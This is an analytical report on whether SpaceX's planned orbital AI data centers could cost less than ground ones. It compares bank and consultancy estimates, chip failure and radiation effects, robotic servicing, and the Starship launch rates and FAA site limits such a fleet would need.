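The most detailed bank estimate is a 14 July 2026 note by Edison Yu and colleagues at Deutsche Bank. Excluding chips, it puts the cost of orbital data centers at about six times that of ground ones now, 1.2 times in 2029 and 0.6 times in 2032, as reported by 龙 in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*.

| Deutsche Bank's stage | Launch cost per kilogram | Cost in orbit per gigawatt | Cost on the ground per gigawatt |
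|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose satellites, 2027 | $1,429 | $115 billion | $20 billion |
| AI1, 2029 | $398 | $27 billion | $23 billion |
| AI2, 2032 | $170 | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| AI3, later | $43 | $9 billion | More than $27 billion |

The bank expects the later AI2 and AI3 satellites to weigh less per kilowatt, with AI3 reaching SpaceX's goal of 100 kilowatts per ton. It also assumes that launch costs will fall as Starship progresses, from $4,933 per kilogram with no reuse of the ship to $398 with partial reuse, $170 with full reuse and eventually $32 with full reuse and quick turnaround.

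Much of the saving the bank forecasts comes from cheaper satellites. It assumes that everything on board except the computing hardware will cost $50,000 per kilowatt in 2027 and $13,000 in 2029, which saves $37 billion per gigawatt regardless of launch costs. Between 2029 and 2032 the orbital total falls by another $12 billion, and at the masses the bank assumes, launch accounts for less than $4 billion of that. The bank expects radiators alone to fall from $8,000 to $1,000 per square metre once SpaceX has made them in volume.

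Deutsche Bank's ground figures look too high because they charge the whole building to its first five years, though it will stand for much longer. The bank takes Epoch's $38 billion of upfront costs, adds five years of running costs at $0.9 billion a year, and subtracts $21 billion for computing hardware, which leaves $21.5 billion. With Epoch's yearly charges, everything except servers and networking costs $13.5 billion over the same period. If the bank's ground costs for later years shrink in the same proportion, they become about $14 billion in 2029 and $16 billion in 2032. Orbit then costs nearly twice as much as the ground in 2029 and about the same in 2032. That is still a good result for SpaceX, but orbit's 40% advantage in the bank's figures comes from charging the whole building to five years.

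Other banks are more cautious. The site that carried 龙's article had reported in June that Barclays estimated that orbital data centers cost three times as much as those on the ground and saw little threat to established operators within ten years. According to SatNews (2026), Nick Jones of BNP Paribas thinks launch costs must fall below about $300 per kilogram for orbital data centers to become viable, particularly as ground infrastructure keeps getting cheaper.

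McKinsey's and Bain's estimates of the break-even launch cost differ by a factor of five or more. In an analysis of Starcloud's business plan, which TechTarget cites through the property firm JLL, McKinsey puts the threshold at $500 per kilogram. Below that, it expects computing in orbit to be cheaper than on the ground, even after paying for replacements and data transmission. Bain thinks launch would have to cost $50 to $100 per kilogram. It estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would today cost about 50% more per kilowatt than a ground facility, with the chips costing the same in both places. Bain thinks orbit could have the advantage by the mid-2030s.

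Bain's present-day comparison is hard to use, because it puts Falcon 9's current launch cost at only about $600 per kilogram, far below anyone else's estimate. Bain also says that launch at this price would cost more than the computers. But it assumes about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights per gigawatt, at 23 tons each, which implies 23 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch cost of about $14,000 per kilowatt. That is little more than half of what Forethought allows for the computers. BCG uses $1,500 per kilogram and estimates that launching a gigawatt would cost about $30 billion, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At the $100 per kilogram that BCG expects in future, the same launch would cost $2 billion.

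The most favourable estimate for orbit, which appears in ForkLog, is that a data center costs $12 per watt on the ground and $18 to $26 per watt in orbit when launch costs about $2,000 per kilogram. Satellites like Starlink's would match the ground cost if launch fell to about $500 per kilogram, and satellites designed for computing would match it at up to $1,000. At $100 per kilogram, orbit would cost $6 to $9 per watt.

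If a computing satellite costs $12 per watt with launch at $1,000 per kilogram and $6 at $100, it must weigh about 7 kilograms per kilowatt and cost about $5 per watt to build. The same reasoning gives about 7.5 kilograms and $8 for the Starlink-type satellite, and both sets fit the $18 to $26 per watt at $2,000 per kilogram quite well. The high break-even launch cost therefore depends on a satellite that weighs half as much per kilowatt as SpaceX's specification for AI1 and costs at most half as much per watt as McCalip's estimate for Starlink.

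### The estimates on a common basis

The table below gives the estimates in billions of dollars per gigawatt of computing power over five years, which is the same as dollars per watt. The last column adds Forethought's $25.6 billion for computing hardware to both the orbital and ground costs. For Turyshev's latest result, it works backwards from the reported percentages and Forethought's grid-connected data center. ForkLog's figures and those in Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* are costs per watt with no stated period. The table treats them as five-year totals.

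| Estimate | Launch cost per kilogram | Orbit, without chips | Ground, without chips | Orbit as a multiple of ground, without chips | Same, with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForkLog | $2,000 | 18–26 | 12 | 1.5–2.2 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | $1,400–1,800 | – | – | – | 3.6 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2027 | $1,429 | 115 | 20 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Futurum | Not given | 75 | 17 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
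| McCalip, July 2026 | Not given | 51 | 16 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2029 | $398 | 27 | 23 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 | 23 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Deutsche Bank, 2032 | $170 | 15 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Turyshev, latest | $100 | 19–23 | 12 | 1.6–1.9 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Forethought, middle | $100 | 9 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| ForkLog | $100 | 6–9 | 12 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 | 5 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

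Including chips lowers every ratio of orbital to ground costs. In McCalip's estimate, an orbital data center costs 3.2 times as much as one on the ground without chips and 1.8 times as much with them, though the difference in dollars is the same. Headlines with "three times" and "twice" may therefore be based on the same estimate.

When analysts assume a launch price of $100 per kilogram, their estimates of the cost of orbit, excluding chips, still range from $6 billion to $23 billion. Mass and maintenance explain some of the difference, but the satellite's price per watt is probably the largest factor. Across all the estimates, that price ranges from about $5 in ForkLog to $50 in Deutsche Bank's 2027 case.

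Assumed lifetimes affect the costs of both orbital and ground data centers. Deutsche Bank charges the full cost of a ground data center's building to the first five years, while Forethought charges a quarter of it. For a building that costs $14 billion per gigawatt, Deutsche Bank's method adds $10.5 billion per gigawatt to the ground total, nearly as much as orbit might save in total.

Interest would favour orbit if SpaceX could borrow at the same rate for buildings and satellites, because it adds proportionally more to the cost of the longer-lived asset. Five years of payments on a 20-year building come to 25% of its price without interest and 51% at 8%, so they roughly double. Five years of payments on a satellite that lasts five years rise by a quarter, from 100% of its price to 125%.

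Lenders are unlikely to offer the same rate for an untried machine that nobody can repossess. The higher rate would also apply to the chips on board, which cost far more than the satellite itself is expected to. Borrowing at 12% instead of 8% would add about $3.5 billion in interest over five years on $25.6 billion of chips. That exceeds the $2.6 billion advantage over the grid in Forethought's middle case.

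### Whether cheap launch is enough

The next table shows how much each change would improve orbit's cost relative to the ground, per kilowatt over five years. It assumes 25 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, except where the mass changes.

| Change | Gain for orbit per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Launch falls from $1,500 to $200 per kilogram | $32,500 |
| Satellite falls from $22 to $10 per watt | $12,000 |
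| Analyst writes off the ground building over 5 years instead of 20 | $10,500 |
| Satellite falls from $10 to $5 per watt | $5,000 |
| Mass falls from 35 to 14 kg per kilowatt, with launch at $200 | $4,200 |
| Ground electricity rises from 6 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $3,900 |
| Launch falls from $200 to $50 per kilogram | $3,800 |
| Interest on the orbiting chips falls from 12% to 8% | $3,500 |

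Critics are right that the fall in launch cost to $200 per kilogram is worth more than any other gain, and that the other gains hardly matter without it. Once launch cost reaches $200, cutting it by another 75% saves less than making the satellite $5 per watt cheaper.

The break-even launch cost therefore depends on the satellite, and the table below gives it for a range of them. It is based on orbit saving $12,500 per kilowatt over five years, the middle of the range estimated earlier. It leaves out the costs of links, operations, interest and failed hardware. Including them would lower the break-even launch costs.

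| Satellite cost per watt, without chips or launch | 14 kg per kilowatt | 25 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $525 | $300 | $190 |
| $8 | $315 | $180 | $110 |
| $10 | $175 | $100 | $60 |
| $12.50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A reasonable central estimate of the break-even launch cost is about $100 per kilogram, for a satellite that weighs 25 kilograms per kilowatt and costs $10 per watt. This agrees with Forethought's result and with the top of Bain's range. The estimate assumes that orbit saves $12,500 per kilowatt, and it is sensitive to that assumption. The break-even cost falls to $40 per kilogram if the saving is $11,000 and rises to $160 if it is $14,000.

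Expensive electricity on the ground would move the break-even launch cost much further. Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour adds $438 to what orbit saves over five years, which raises the break-even cost by about $18 per kilogram. At 15 cents instead of 6, it would be around $260 per kilogram, which Starship might reach with fairly modest reuse.

Even with free launches, each kilowatt in orbit would cost about $2,500 more than on the ground if the satellites cost $15 per watt to build, the high end of what looks achievable in mass production.

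## What do short lives and failed chips add to the cost?

The break-even launch costs estimated so far are based on the assumption that every kilowatt SpaceX launches runs for five years. But chips fail, solar cells lose output, and retiring a satellite takes all its hardware out of service, including parts that still work. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* quotes Musk as saying in October 2025 that AI satellites add computing capacity "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Without maintenance, failed parts aren't repaired, so a satellite delivers less computing over its life than its launch-day rating suggests, and each unit of computing costs more.

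### Losing 9% of the chips each year

Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses 9% of its remaining computing every year. After *n* years, the share still working is 0.91ⁿ.

| Years in orbit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips still working | 91% | 83% | 75% | 69% | 62% |

After five years, chip failures have cut computing capacity by 38%. Forethought adds the same 38% to the cost of launch and everything else except the chips. It adds nothing to the cost of the chips because operators on the ground also have to replace failed ones. But a technician on the ground can put the new chip in the old slot, whereas in orbit the failed chip's share of the solar panels and radiators sits idle.

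The 38% is the loss at the end of the fifth year, when it is largest. The average loss over the five years is about 20%, which matches the roughly 20% of extra chips that McCalip budgets for. SpaceX would need 25% more satellites (1/0.8) to deliver as much total computing as a fleet without failures, and 60% more to have full capacity at the end of year five without further launches. SpaceX plans to launch continuously, so 25% seems the fairest figure, and Forethought's 38% is somewhat cautious.

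If SpaceX needs even 25% more satellites to do the same work, the break-even launch cost falls from the central estimate of $100 per kilogram to zero. That estimate was for a satellite that weighs 25 kilograms per kilowatt, costs $10 per watt and saves $12,500 per kilowatt on the ground. With 1.25 satellites doing the work of one, SpaceX can spend only $10,000 on each kilowatt of satellite, and building the satellite uses up all of that.

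| Satellite cost per watt | Break-even launch cost, no failures | With 25% more satellites | With 38% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $300 | $200 | $160 |
| $8 | $180 | $80 | $40 |
| $10 | $100 | $0 | Below zero |

Forethought still finds orbit slightly cheaper than a grid-connected data center at $100 per kilogram, because it assumes a much cheaper satellite. Its middle case includes $9.4 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware, and about $2.6 billion of that covers the failures. Without the failures, orbit's cost advantage over the grid would double from $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion.

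SpaceX may be able to offset part of the loss. AI1's chips can draw 150 kilowatts at peak but average 120, so as some fail, the others could run harder and use the spare power. If 9% fail each year, the satellite could keep using its full 120 kilowatts for a little over two years, until a fifth of the chips have failed. It would still lose some computing, because chips do less work per watt at full power.

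### Where the 9% comes from

Forethought's failure rate of 9% a year comes from chips on the ground. Meta ran a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days and recorded 419 failures. At that pace, a year's failures would equal 17% of the number of chips, nearly twice Forethought's rate. The 9% probably counts only the 148 failures that Meta blamed on the chips and the 72 it blamed on their memory, which together come to 9% a year. A restart may have fixed some of these, so fewer than 9% of the chips may die each year.

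In his August paper on maintenance, Turyshev assumes that 12% of computing modules fail each year. Each module uses five kilowatts, enough for two or three chips in a rack like the GB300, so his rate per chip is probably lower than Forethought's. He calls the 12% a design assumption that flight data will have to replace.

Chips could fail less often in orbit than on the ground, since there is no dust or humidity and a satellite in constant sunlight has a fairly steady temperature. SpaceX could also run the chips for a few weeks before launch to remove those that fail early. But the vibration of launch can damage solder and connectors in ways that show up only later, and AI1's hot coolant will shorten the life of its chips. Radiation can also cause latch-up, a short circuit inside a chip that can destroy it.

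If chips did fail more often in orbit, the cost would rise much faster than Forethought's method implies, because SpaceX would lose chips that a ground operator would keep. Suppose 12% of chips fail each year in orbit and 9% on the ground. Each orbital chip then does about 7% less work over five years, and replacing that work takes another $2 billion of chips per gigawatt. The extra satellites add about $0.6 billion by Forethought's rule. Together these cancel orbit's $2.6 billion advantage over the grid in Forethought's middle case. At 18% in orbit, the extra chips alone would cost $6.6 billion.

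When a whole satellite fails, its working chips are lost too. Turyshev wants the annual risk of this to be no more than 1% to 3% for a 100-kilowatt satellite. At 2% a year, SpaceX would need about 5% more of everything, including an extra $1.3 billion of chips per gigawatt. Debris collisions look like a small part of the risk so far, since Forethought counts no confirmed debris failures in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flight. Steering faults are more common and cause roughly a fifth of all spacecraft failures.

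### What radiation does to AI chips

Radiation slowly builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until transistors leak or stop switching properly. It also flips individual bits in memory. A chip behind 10 millimetres of aluminium in a Sun-synchronous orbit at 550 kilometres receives a dose of about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years.

Google tested the radiation tolerance of its Trillium AI chip with a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons. According to Forethought, the chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, which is 2.7 times the dose expected over five years. The chip had no permanent faults up to 15,000 rads, or 20 times the expected five-year dose. NASA has tested Nvidia chips to 6,000 rads without a permanent failure. Each test covered only a few chips.

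These results matter because SpaceX has little choice but to fly ordinary chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules out radiation-hardened chips, which are expensive, slower and several generations behind.

The safety margin shrinks quickly with altitude. By Forethought's rule of thumb, the flux of trapped protons rises about tenfold for every 300 kilometres. At AI1's planned 600 kilometres, the dose would be about 220 rads a year, or 1,100 over five years, still below the level at which memory malfunctioned in Google's test. But many later satellites would fly higher. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026) models SpaceX's application as 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. Forethought puts the dose at 800 kilometres at 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, so memory could start to malfunction within one or two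 years. At 1,000 kilometres, the rule of thumb gives nearly 5,000 rads a year, and a chip would pass the highest dose in Google's test in a little over three years.

More shielding would help. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimetre shell costs about $200,000 at $500 per kilogram, which implies a mass of 400 kilograms. That would add more than three kilograms per kilowatt to AI1. Launching the shielding would cost $5,000 per kilowatt at $1,500 per kilogram, but only about $330 at $100 per kilogram. Cheap launches would therefore make the higher orbits much more practical.

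Bit flips look less serious because error-correcting codes fix nearly all of the hundreds a day that a chip like the H100 would have in its memory. Forethought estimates that each chip would have between 0.01 and 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year, and reports that Google measured about one for every ten million inferences. A chatbot could tolerate that rate, but training is more exposed because the chips work together on one long calculation. At Forethought's rates, 100,000 chips would have between three and 27 uncorrectable errors a day, and a bad one could corrupt a saved copy of the model.

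There is still little evidence from orbit. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying an H100 in 2025, and the chip has run Google's Gemma language model there, as *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) mentions. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* gives the satellite's expected working life as about 11 months. A single chip with a 9% annual failure rate has a 92% chance of lasting that long, so its survival would be almost no help in distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 20%. A few AI1 prototypes would provide much better evidence. If each carries 72 chips, as a GB300 rack does, three would lose about 19 chips in a year at a 9% failure rate and about 39 at 18%.

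### Ageing solar panels

Forethought assumes that cheap silicon solar cells lose 8% of their output each year in orbit, which leaves 66% after five years. To still supply full power at the end, the array must start about 1.5 times as large as it would be without this loss. For panels like those of Starlink V3, the extra area accounts for six of the 17.6 kilograms needed for each kilowatt of continuous power. Building and launching those six kilograms costs about $9,400 if the launch price is $1,500 per kilogram, and about $1,000 if it is $100.

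Some solar cells age very slowly, such as those on China's Gaofen-3 satellite, which lose about 0.18% of their output a year. But space-grade cells like these cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $0.20 to $0.50 for silicon, so a kilowatt of them would cost at least $50,000. Oversized silicon panels are cheaper, even at today's launch costs.

SpaceX may not need the whole allowance, because the chips fail at about the same rate as the panels lose power. After five years, 62% of the chips would still work and the panels would produce 66% of their original power. An array with no spare capacity could keep every surviving chip running at its original power, but could not run them harder to make up for the failed ones. Forethought does not model this overlap but expects the savings from it to be modest.

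Ageing could also explain why, by October, AI1's planned panels had grown to more than 250 kilowatts. If output fell 8% a year, a 250-kilowatt array would still produce about 165 kilowatts after five years, a little more than the 150 kilowatts of the June design. If that is the reason, the extra panels add mass without adding computing.

### What a five-year satellite throws away

A short-lived satellite wastes little of its chips' useful life, because ground operators also replace their chips every few years. Forethought uses the same reasoning to defend cheap solar cells, arguing that there is little point in paying for panels that last 15 or 20 years if the chips they power will be out of date after five. On this view, the only real waste is the rest of the satellite and the cost of launching it.

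If the same 25-kilogram, $10-per-watt satellite used Turyshev's computing modules, which weigh about five kilograms per kilowatt, the other 20 kilograms could in principle serve a second set of chips for another five years. Retiring those 20 kilograms with the first set would waste half their value.

| Per kilowatt of computing | Launch at $1,500 per kilogram | Launch at $100 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
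| Building the reusable parts | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Launching them (20 kg) | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Half of the total, wasted after five years | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Waste compared with the price of the chips | 78% | 23% |

With launch at $1,500 per kilogram, discarding each AI1 would waste about $2.4 million of useful equipment. At $100 per kilogram it would waste $720,000, of which $600,000 is the cost of building the satellite. The true waste would be smaller, because silicon panels that lose 8% a year would produce only 43% of their original output after ten years. The reply is therefore weak at Falcon 9's costs, but it would be good if launch became cheap.

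Ground operators can wait to see whether old chips are worth keeping, but SpaceX has to decide before launch. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's report points out that a ground data center can keep five-year-old chips running if they are still useful, replace them early if much better ones arrive, or sell them. A satellite has to come down after about five years regardless. In Epoch's model, keeping the computing equipment for seven years instead of five cuts the yearly cost by almost a fifth.

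SpaceX would also have nothing to resell. About a fifth of the satellites retired each year would burn up in the atmosphere, and some or all of the rest would move to a distant disposal orbit, according to *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*.

Longer lives would spread each satellite's cost over more computing. BCG says today's satellites typically operate for five to seven years. At a 9% failure rate, one that lasted seven years would deliver 28% more total computing than one that lasted five, although the extra computing would come from old chips.

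Turyshev has a formula for how much that ageing matters. If a fraction *λ* of the chips fails each year and the performance per watt of new chips improves at a rate *g*, the value of a satellite's computing relative to the newest chips falls as e^(−(*λ*+*g*)*t*). Over a life of *T* years, this raises the cost of each unit of computing by a factor of

*Π* = (*λ* + *g*)*T* / (1 − e^(−(*λ*+*g*)*T*))

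Suppose performance per watt doubles every two years, so that *g* is about 0.35. Over five years, the factor is 2.1 if chips never fail and 2.5 if 9% fail each year. A ground operator who keeps chips for five years also has a factor of 2.1, so failures make orbital infrastructure only about 18% more expensive by comparison. The penalty is less than 25% because most failures happen after the chips have lost much of their value. With this correction, the break-even launch cost for a $10-per-watt satellite would be about $25 per kilogram instead of zero.

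### Replacing the computers in orbit

SpaceX could avoid some of the waste by putting new computers into old satellites. In an August paper, Turyshev works out what this would take for a one-megawatt cluster of ten 100-kilowatt satellites, with a total of 200 removable computing modules that robots replace every four years. On his assumptions, the robots would also make about 70 unplanned replacements a year, 24 of them computing modules. Planned upgrades would add another 323 to 349 jobs, so they would make up most of the work.

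Replacing the whole five-ton satellites every four years would mean launching 12.5 tons per megawatt each year. Replacing only the computing modules would take 1.25 tons, but the cluster also needs pumps, batteries, robot parts, propellant and packaging, which bring the total to between 5.3 and 9 tons. His central estimate is 6.6 tons, 47% less than the mass needed to replace whole satellites.

His later paper puts the cargo saving at 43%, according to Tomaswick. That fits the August figures well. The cost of each completed calculation falls by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are expensive and SpaceX has to buy them either way.

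The saving also depends on how long the cluster lasts. In Turyshev's central case, robots, spare parts and a reserve satellite raise the cluster's initial mass from 49 to about 61 tons, or about five tons a year over 12 years. Supplies add 6.6 tons a year, bringing the total to nearly 12, almost as much as replacing the satellites every four years. But the repairable cluster delivers more computing because it replaces failed modules. It would need about a quarter less mass than a disposable cluster with enough extra satellites to match its computing.

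Replacing even less of the hardware is worse. If the robots swap only the AI chips and leave the old memory and networking in place, the new chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Tomaswick reports that this system does 17% less computing and costs 15% more than one with all its computing hardware replaced. If the 15% refers to the cost per calculation, the operator spends only about 5% less in total for 17% less computing.

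Nobody has shown that robots can do this kind of work reliably. A five-kilowatt module that loses its coolant heats up by about 0.4 °C a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute, so the robot has to cut the module's power before opening the cooling connection. Even if 99.9% of jobs succeeded, the onboard robots in a gigawatt of satellites would be unable to finish about 400 jobs a year. Robots on the International Space Station have replaced batteries and cameras, but only occasionally and under remote control. A human crew of four to six would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, according to an estimate by Turyshev reported in *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026).

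BCG thinks robotic servicing could make satellites last two to three times as long, but it expects the technology to take at least ten years to mature. The first Starmind satellites will probably have to pay for themselves in about five years, with the chips they carry at launch.

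## Could SpaceX build and launch enough satellites?

SpaceX's satellites will last only about five years, so it will have to keep launching replacements at a high rate for as long as it runs the constellation. Those flights also need to be cheap, and a high flight rate lowers the cost of each one by spreading the launch site's fixed costs over more flights.

The spaceport SpaceX plans in Louisiana suggests how large those costs could be. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, puts the investment at $100 billion or more. Paying off $100 billion over 20 years at 8% interest would take about $10.2 billion a year. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX has designed the site for more than 30 flights a day, which is about 11,000 a year.

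| Flights a year from Louisiana | Site cost per flight | Per kilogram, at 100 tons a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $102 million | $1,020 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $102 |
| 5,000 | $2 million | $20 |
| 11,000 | $0.9 million | $9 |

At 1,000 flights a year, the site alone would cost as much per kilogram as the central estimate of the break-even launch cost. The pad costs in the table are somewhat too high because part of the money will go to housing and a propellant plant.

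Reuse also lowers launch costs only if SpaceX flies often. If each ship can fly 25 times and SpaceX makes 145 flights a year, it needs only six new ships a year, and the whole cost of a factory built to make hundreds is spread over those six. Since Starmind becomes affordable only after launch costs have fallen, SpaceX would have to build up the flight rate with Starlink first or launch the early AI satellites at a loss.

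### The flight-rate arithmetic

SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At AI1's rating of 70 kilowatts per ton, that means lifting 1.43 million tons a year. The current version of Starship, designed to carry 100 tons, would have to fly 14,300 times a year, or 39 times a day. The planned 200-ton version would have to fly 7,100 times a year.

Maintaining a constellation of a million AI1 satellites would take fewer flights. SpaceX would replace 200,000 satellites a year, with a total mass of 340,000 to 430,000 tons. At 100 tons per flight, that would take 3,400 to 4,300 flights a year. The table repeats both calculations for heavier and lighter satellites.

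| Satellite mass per kilowatt | 100 GW a year, 100-ton flights | 100 GW a year, 200-ton flights | Replacing a fifth of a million satellites, 100-ton flights | Same, 200-ton flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (SpaceX's long-term goal) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 14 kg (AI1, if its rating uses average power) | 14,300 | 7,100 | 3,400 | 1,700 |
| 18 kg (AI1, if its rating uses peak power) | 17,900 | 8,900 | 4,300 | 2,100 |
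| 25 kg | 25,000 | 12,500 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 40 kg | 40,000 | 20,000 | 9,600 | 4,800 |

SpaceX's prospectus says the 100-gigawatt goal will take thousands of launches a year. That is right if Starship carries 200 tons and the satellites are as light as AI1's rating implies. With 100-ton payloads, the goal takes at least 10,000 launches, even if SpaceX eventually makes the satellites as light as it hopes.

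The goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year also doesn't fit a fleet of a million satellites of AI1's size. SpaceX would need 833,000 of them a year, so it would reach a million in about 14 months. If each satellite lasts five years, the fleet would grow to 500 gigawatts, and a million satellites could supply that only if each had four times AI1's computing power.

### Weight or volume

These figures assume that weight limits how many satellites Starship can carry, but its payload bay may run out of room first. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy 2026) cites a report by the news site Teslarati that one Starship can carry 30 to 50 AI1 satellites. By weight, a 100-ton flight should carry 47 to 58. If a flight can carry only 30, either they fill the bay or each weighs as much as 3.3 tons (28 kilograms per kilowatt), which is well within the range that seems likely for the first satellites.

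SpaceX has not published AI1's folded size, so whether 50 satellites would fit in one launch can only be estimated roughly. The company has advertised a payload bay of about 1,000 cubic metres, which gives each satellite 20 cubic metres. If the computers, tanks and frame take up five of those, the remaining 15 have to hold about 710 square metres of solar panel and radiator. The folded layers could then average about two centimetres thick, including the gaps between them. That looks feasible but tight, particularly for radiators full of liquid. The larger solar panels reported in October would cover about 1,000 square metres, leaving less than 1.5 centimetres per layer.

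A 200-ton load of about 100 satellites would leave only seven millimetres per layer in the same bay. Doubling Starship's payload would therefore not halve the number of flights unless SpaceX also made the bay bigger. A 100-ton flight could lift only 21 satellites that weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt, so they would have plenty of room. At 30 satellites a flight, maintaining the constellation would take 6,700 flights a year, and adding 100 gigawatts would take 27,800.

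### How many launches the US allows

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American launches and limits how many each site can host. Forethought puts the current combined limit for Starship at 145 launches a year. Official documents confirm that total, but SpaceX can't yet use most of those launches.

| Site | Launches a year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | The FAA authorises this rate now |
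| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | The FAA has finished its environmental review, but SpaceX still needs a licence for the site |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | SpaceX must wait for an FAA airspace study and a revised Air Force decision |
| Total | 145 | |

The Texas figure comes from the FAA's project page for the *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. For 39A, the FAA's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle* warns that finishing the review does not guarantee a licence, since SpaceX must also meet safety, risk and indemnification requirements. The remaining 76 launches come from the Department of the Air Force's *Starship-Super Heavy at Cape Canaveral Space Force Station Environmental Impact Statement*. The FAA announced only on 29 September that it would prepare a supplemental statement for that site, according to Jspace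 News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026).

If SpaceX devoted all 145 flights to Starmind, at 100 tons each, it could launch about one gigawatt of satellites a year if they match AI1's rating, or 0.6 gigawatts if they weigh 25 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought estimates about 0.5 gigawatts. Each satellite lasts five years, so at 0.6 gigawatts a year the fleet would level off at about three gigawatts. Forethought thinks the launch limit would have to rise at least 35-fold, to about 5,000 launches a year, before orbit could hold a substantial share of the world's AI computing.

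SpaceX has asked to raise the Starbase limit to 100 launches a year, and later to 456. The FAA is still deciding what its review should cover and is taking comments until 7 December. Its review of 39A took more than a year and a half, and a similar pace would bring a decision on Starbase around mid-2028. The decision could come sooner under a Trump administration proposal, mentioned in E&E News' *SpaceX unveils plans for massive Louisiana launch site*, to let the FAA waive environmental reviews for new launch permits. If the FAA approves all 456, the total for the three sites would rise to 576 launches a year.

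Starbase may be of little use to Starmind, though. Under the proposal, rockets would leave on bearings between 40 and 115 degrees from north, Jspace News reports. From Starbase's latitude of 26 degrees, a launch on a bearing of 40 degrees leads to an orbit tilted about 55 degrees to the equator, because

cos *i* = cos 26° × sin 40°

where *i* is the tilt. AI1's Sun-synchronous orbit has a tilt of about 98 degrees. Turning from one orbit to the other would take more than five kilometres per second, about 70% of the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Unless the FAA approves other bearings, SpaceX will have to launch AI satellites from elsewhere and keep Starbase for Starlink and other missions.

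TecStudio's *SpaceX diz à FAA que regras de espaço aéreo, e não foguetes* (2026) reports that SpaceX told the FAA that airspace rules, rather than rockets, keep it from launching 10,000 times a year. That is a bold claim, because SpaceX has yet to reuse the rocket's upper stage. But the complaint has some merit, because the FAA has to close airspace for launches and landings, and 10,000 launches a year would mean 27 launches and 55 landings a day.

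The Louisiana site is the only announced site of the right size. It covers 125,000 acres, and SpaceX plans to start construction in 2027 and launch the first Starship there in 2029, according to Axios' *SpaceX comes to Louisiana with $100B new Starbase* (2026). E&E News gives 2030 as the opening date. Louisiana Economic Development expects five launch complexes with two pads each, so 30 flights a day would mean three from every pad. No orbital launch pad has ever sustained even one flight a day. If SpaceX reached that rate, about 11,000 flights a year, it could maintain a million satellites even at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. With 100-ton payloads, it could add 100 gigawatts a year only if the satellites weighed no more than about 11 kilograms per kilowatt, which is below AI1's rating.

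### One gigawatt, four gigawatts, a hundred

Even one gigawatt of computing in orbit, roughly the size of one large data center campus on the ground, would require frequent Starship launches. Tomaswick reports that, in Turyshev's latest analysis, renewing its computing modules takes about 12,000 tons of cargo a year. That is 2.3 Starship flights or 10 to 13 Falcon 9 flights a week. In 2025, SpaceX flew just over three Falcons a week.

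The August paper by Turyshev implies fewer Starship flights, one to two a week. The larger estimate involves 320,000 new modules a year. That is more than a gigawatt would contain, but it is close to the number of planned replacements of all kinds that the August rates imply, so the 12,000 tons may include pumps, batteries and other parts as well as computers.

Disposable satellites might need fewer flights than repairable ones. A gigawatt of AI1s weighs 14,300 tons at the rated mass, and replacing a fifth of them each year takes 29 flights. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, replacing them takes 80 flights, still fewer than the 120 a year in Turyshev's larger estimate.

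Forethought outlines a slow and a fast path to larger fleets. In the slow scenario, Starship has many setbacks and reaches rapid reuse only in mid-2030. SpaceX builds a third factory and has produced 18 Starships by 2031. Each flies every six days, and their 1,095 flights that year put about four gigawatts into orbit. On the ground, forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of data center construction by 2030.

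In the fast scenario, Starship starts deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, which it has done, and reaches rapid reuse by 2027. SpaceX adds two factories by the end of 2027 and has at least 48 Starships by early 2028, each able to fly again within a day. The fleet makes more than 10,000 flights in 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts of computing is running in orbit by the end of 2030. If the satellites weigh about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, as the slow scenario implies, launching 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 flights from 2028 through 2030.

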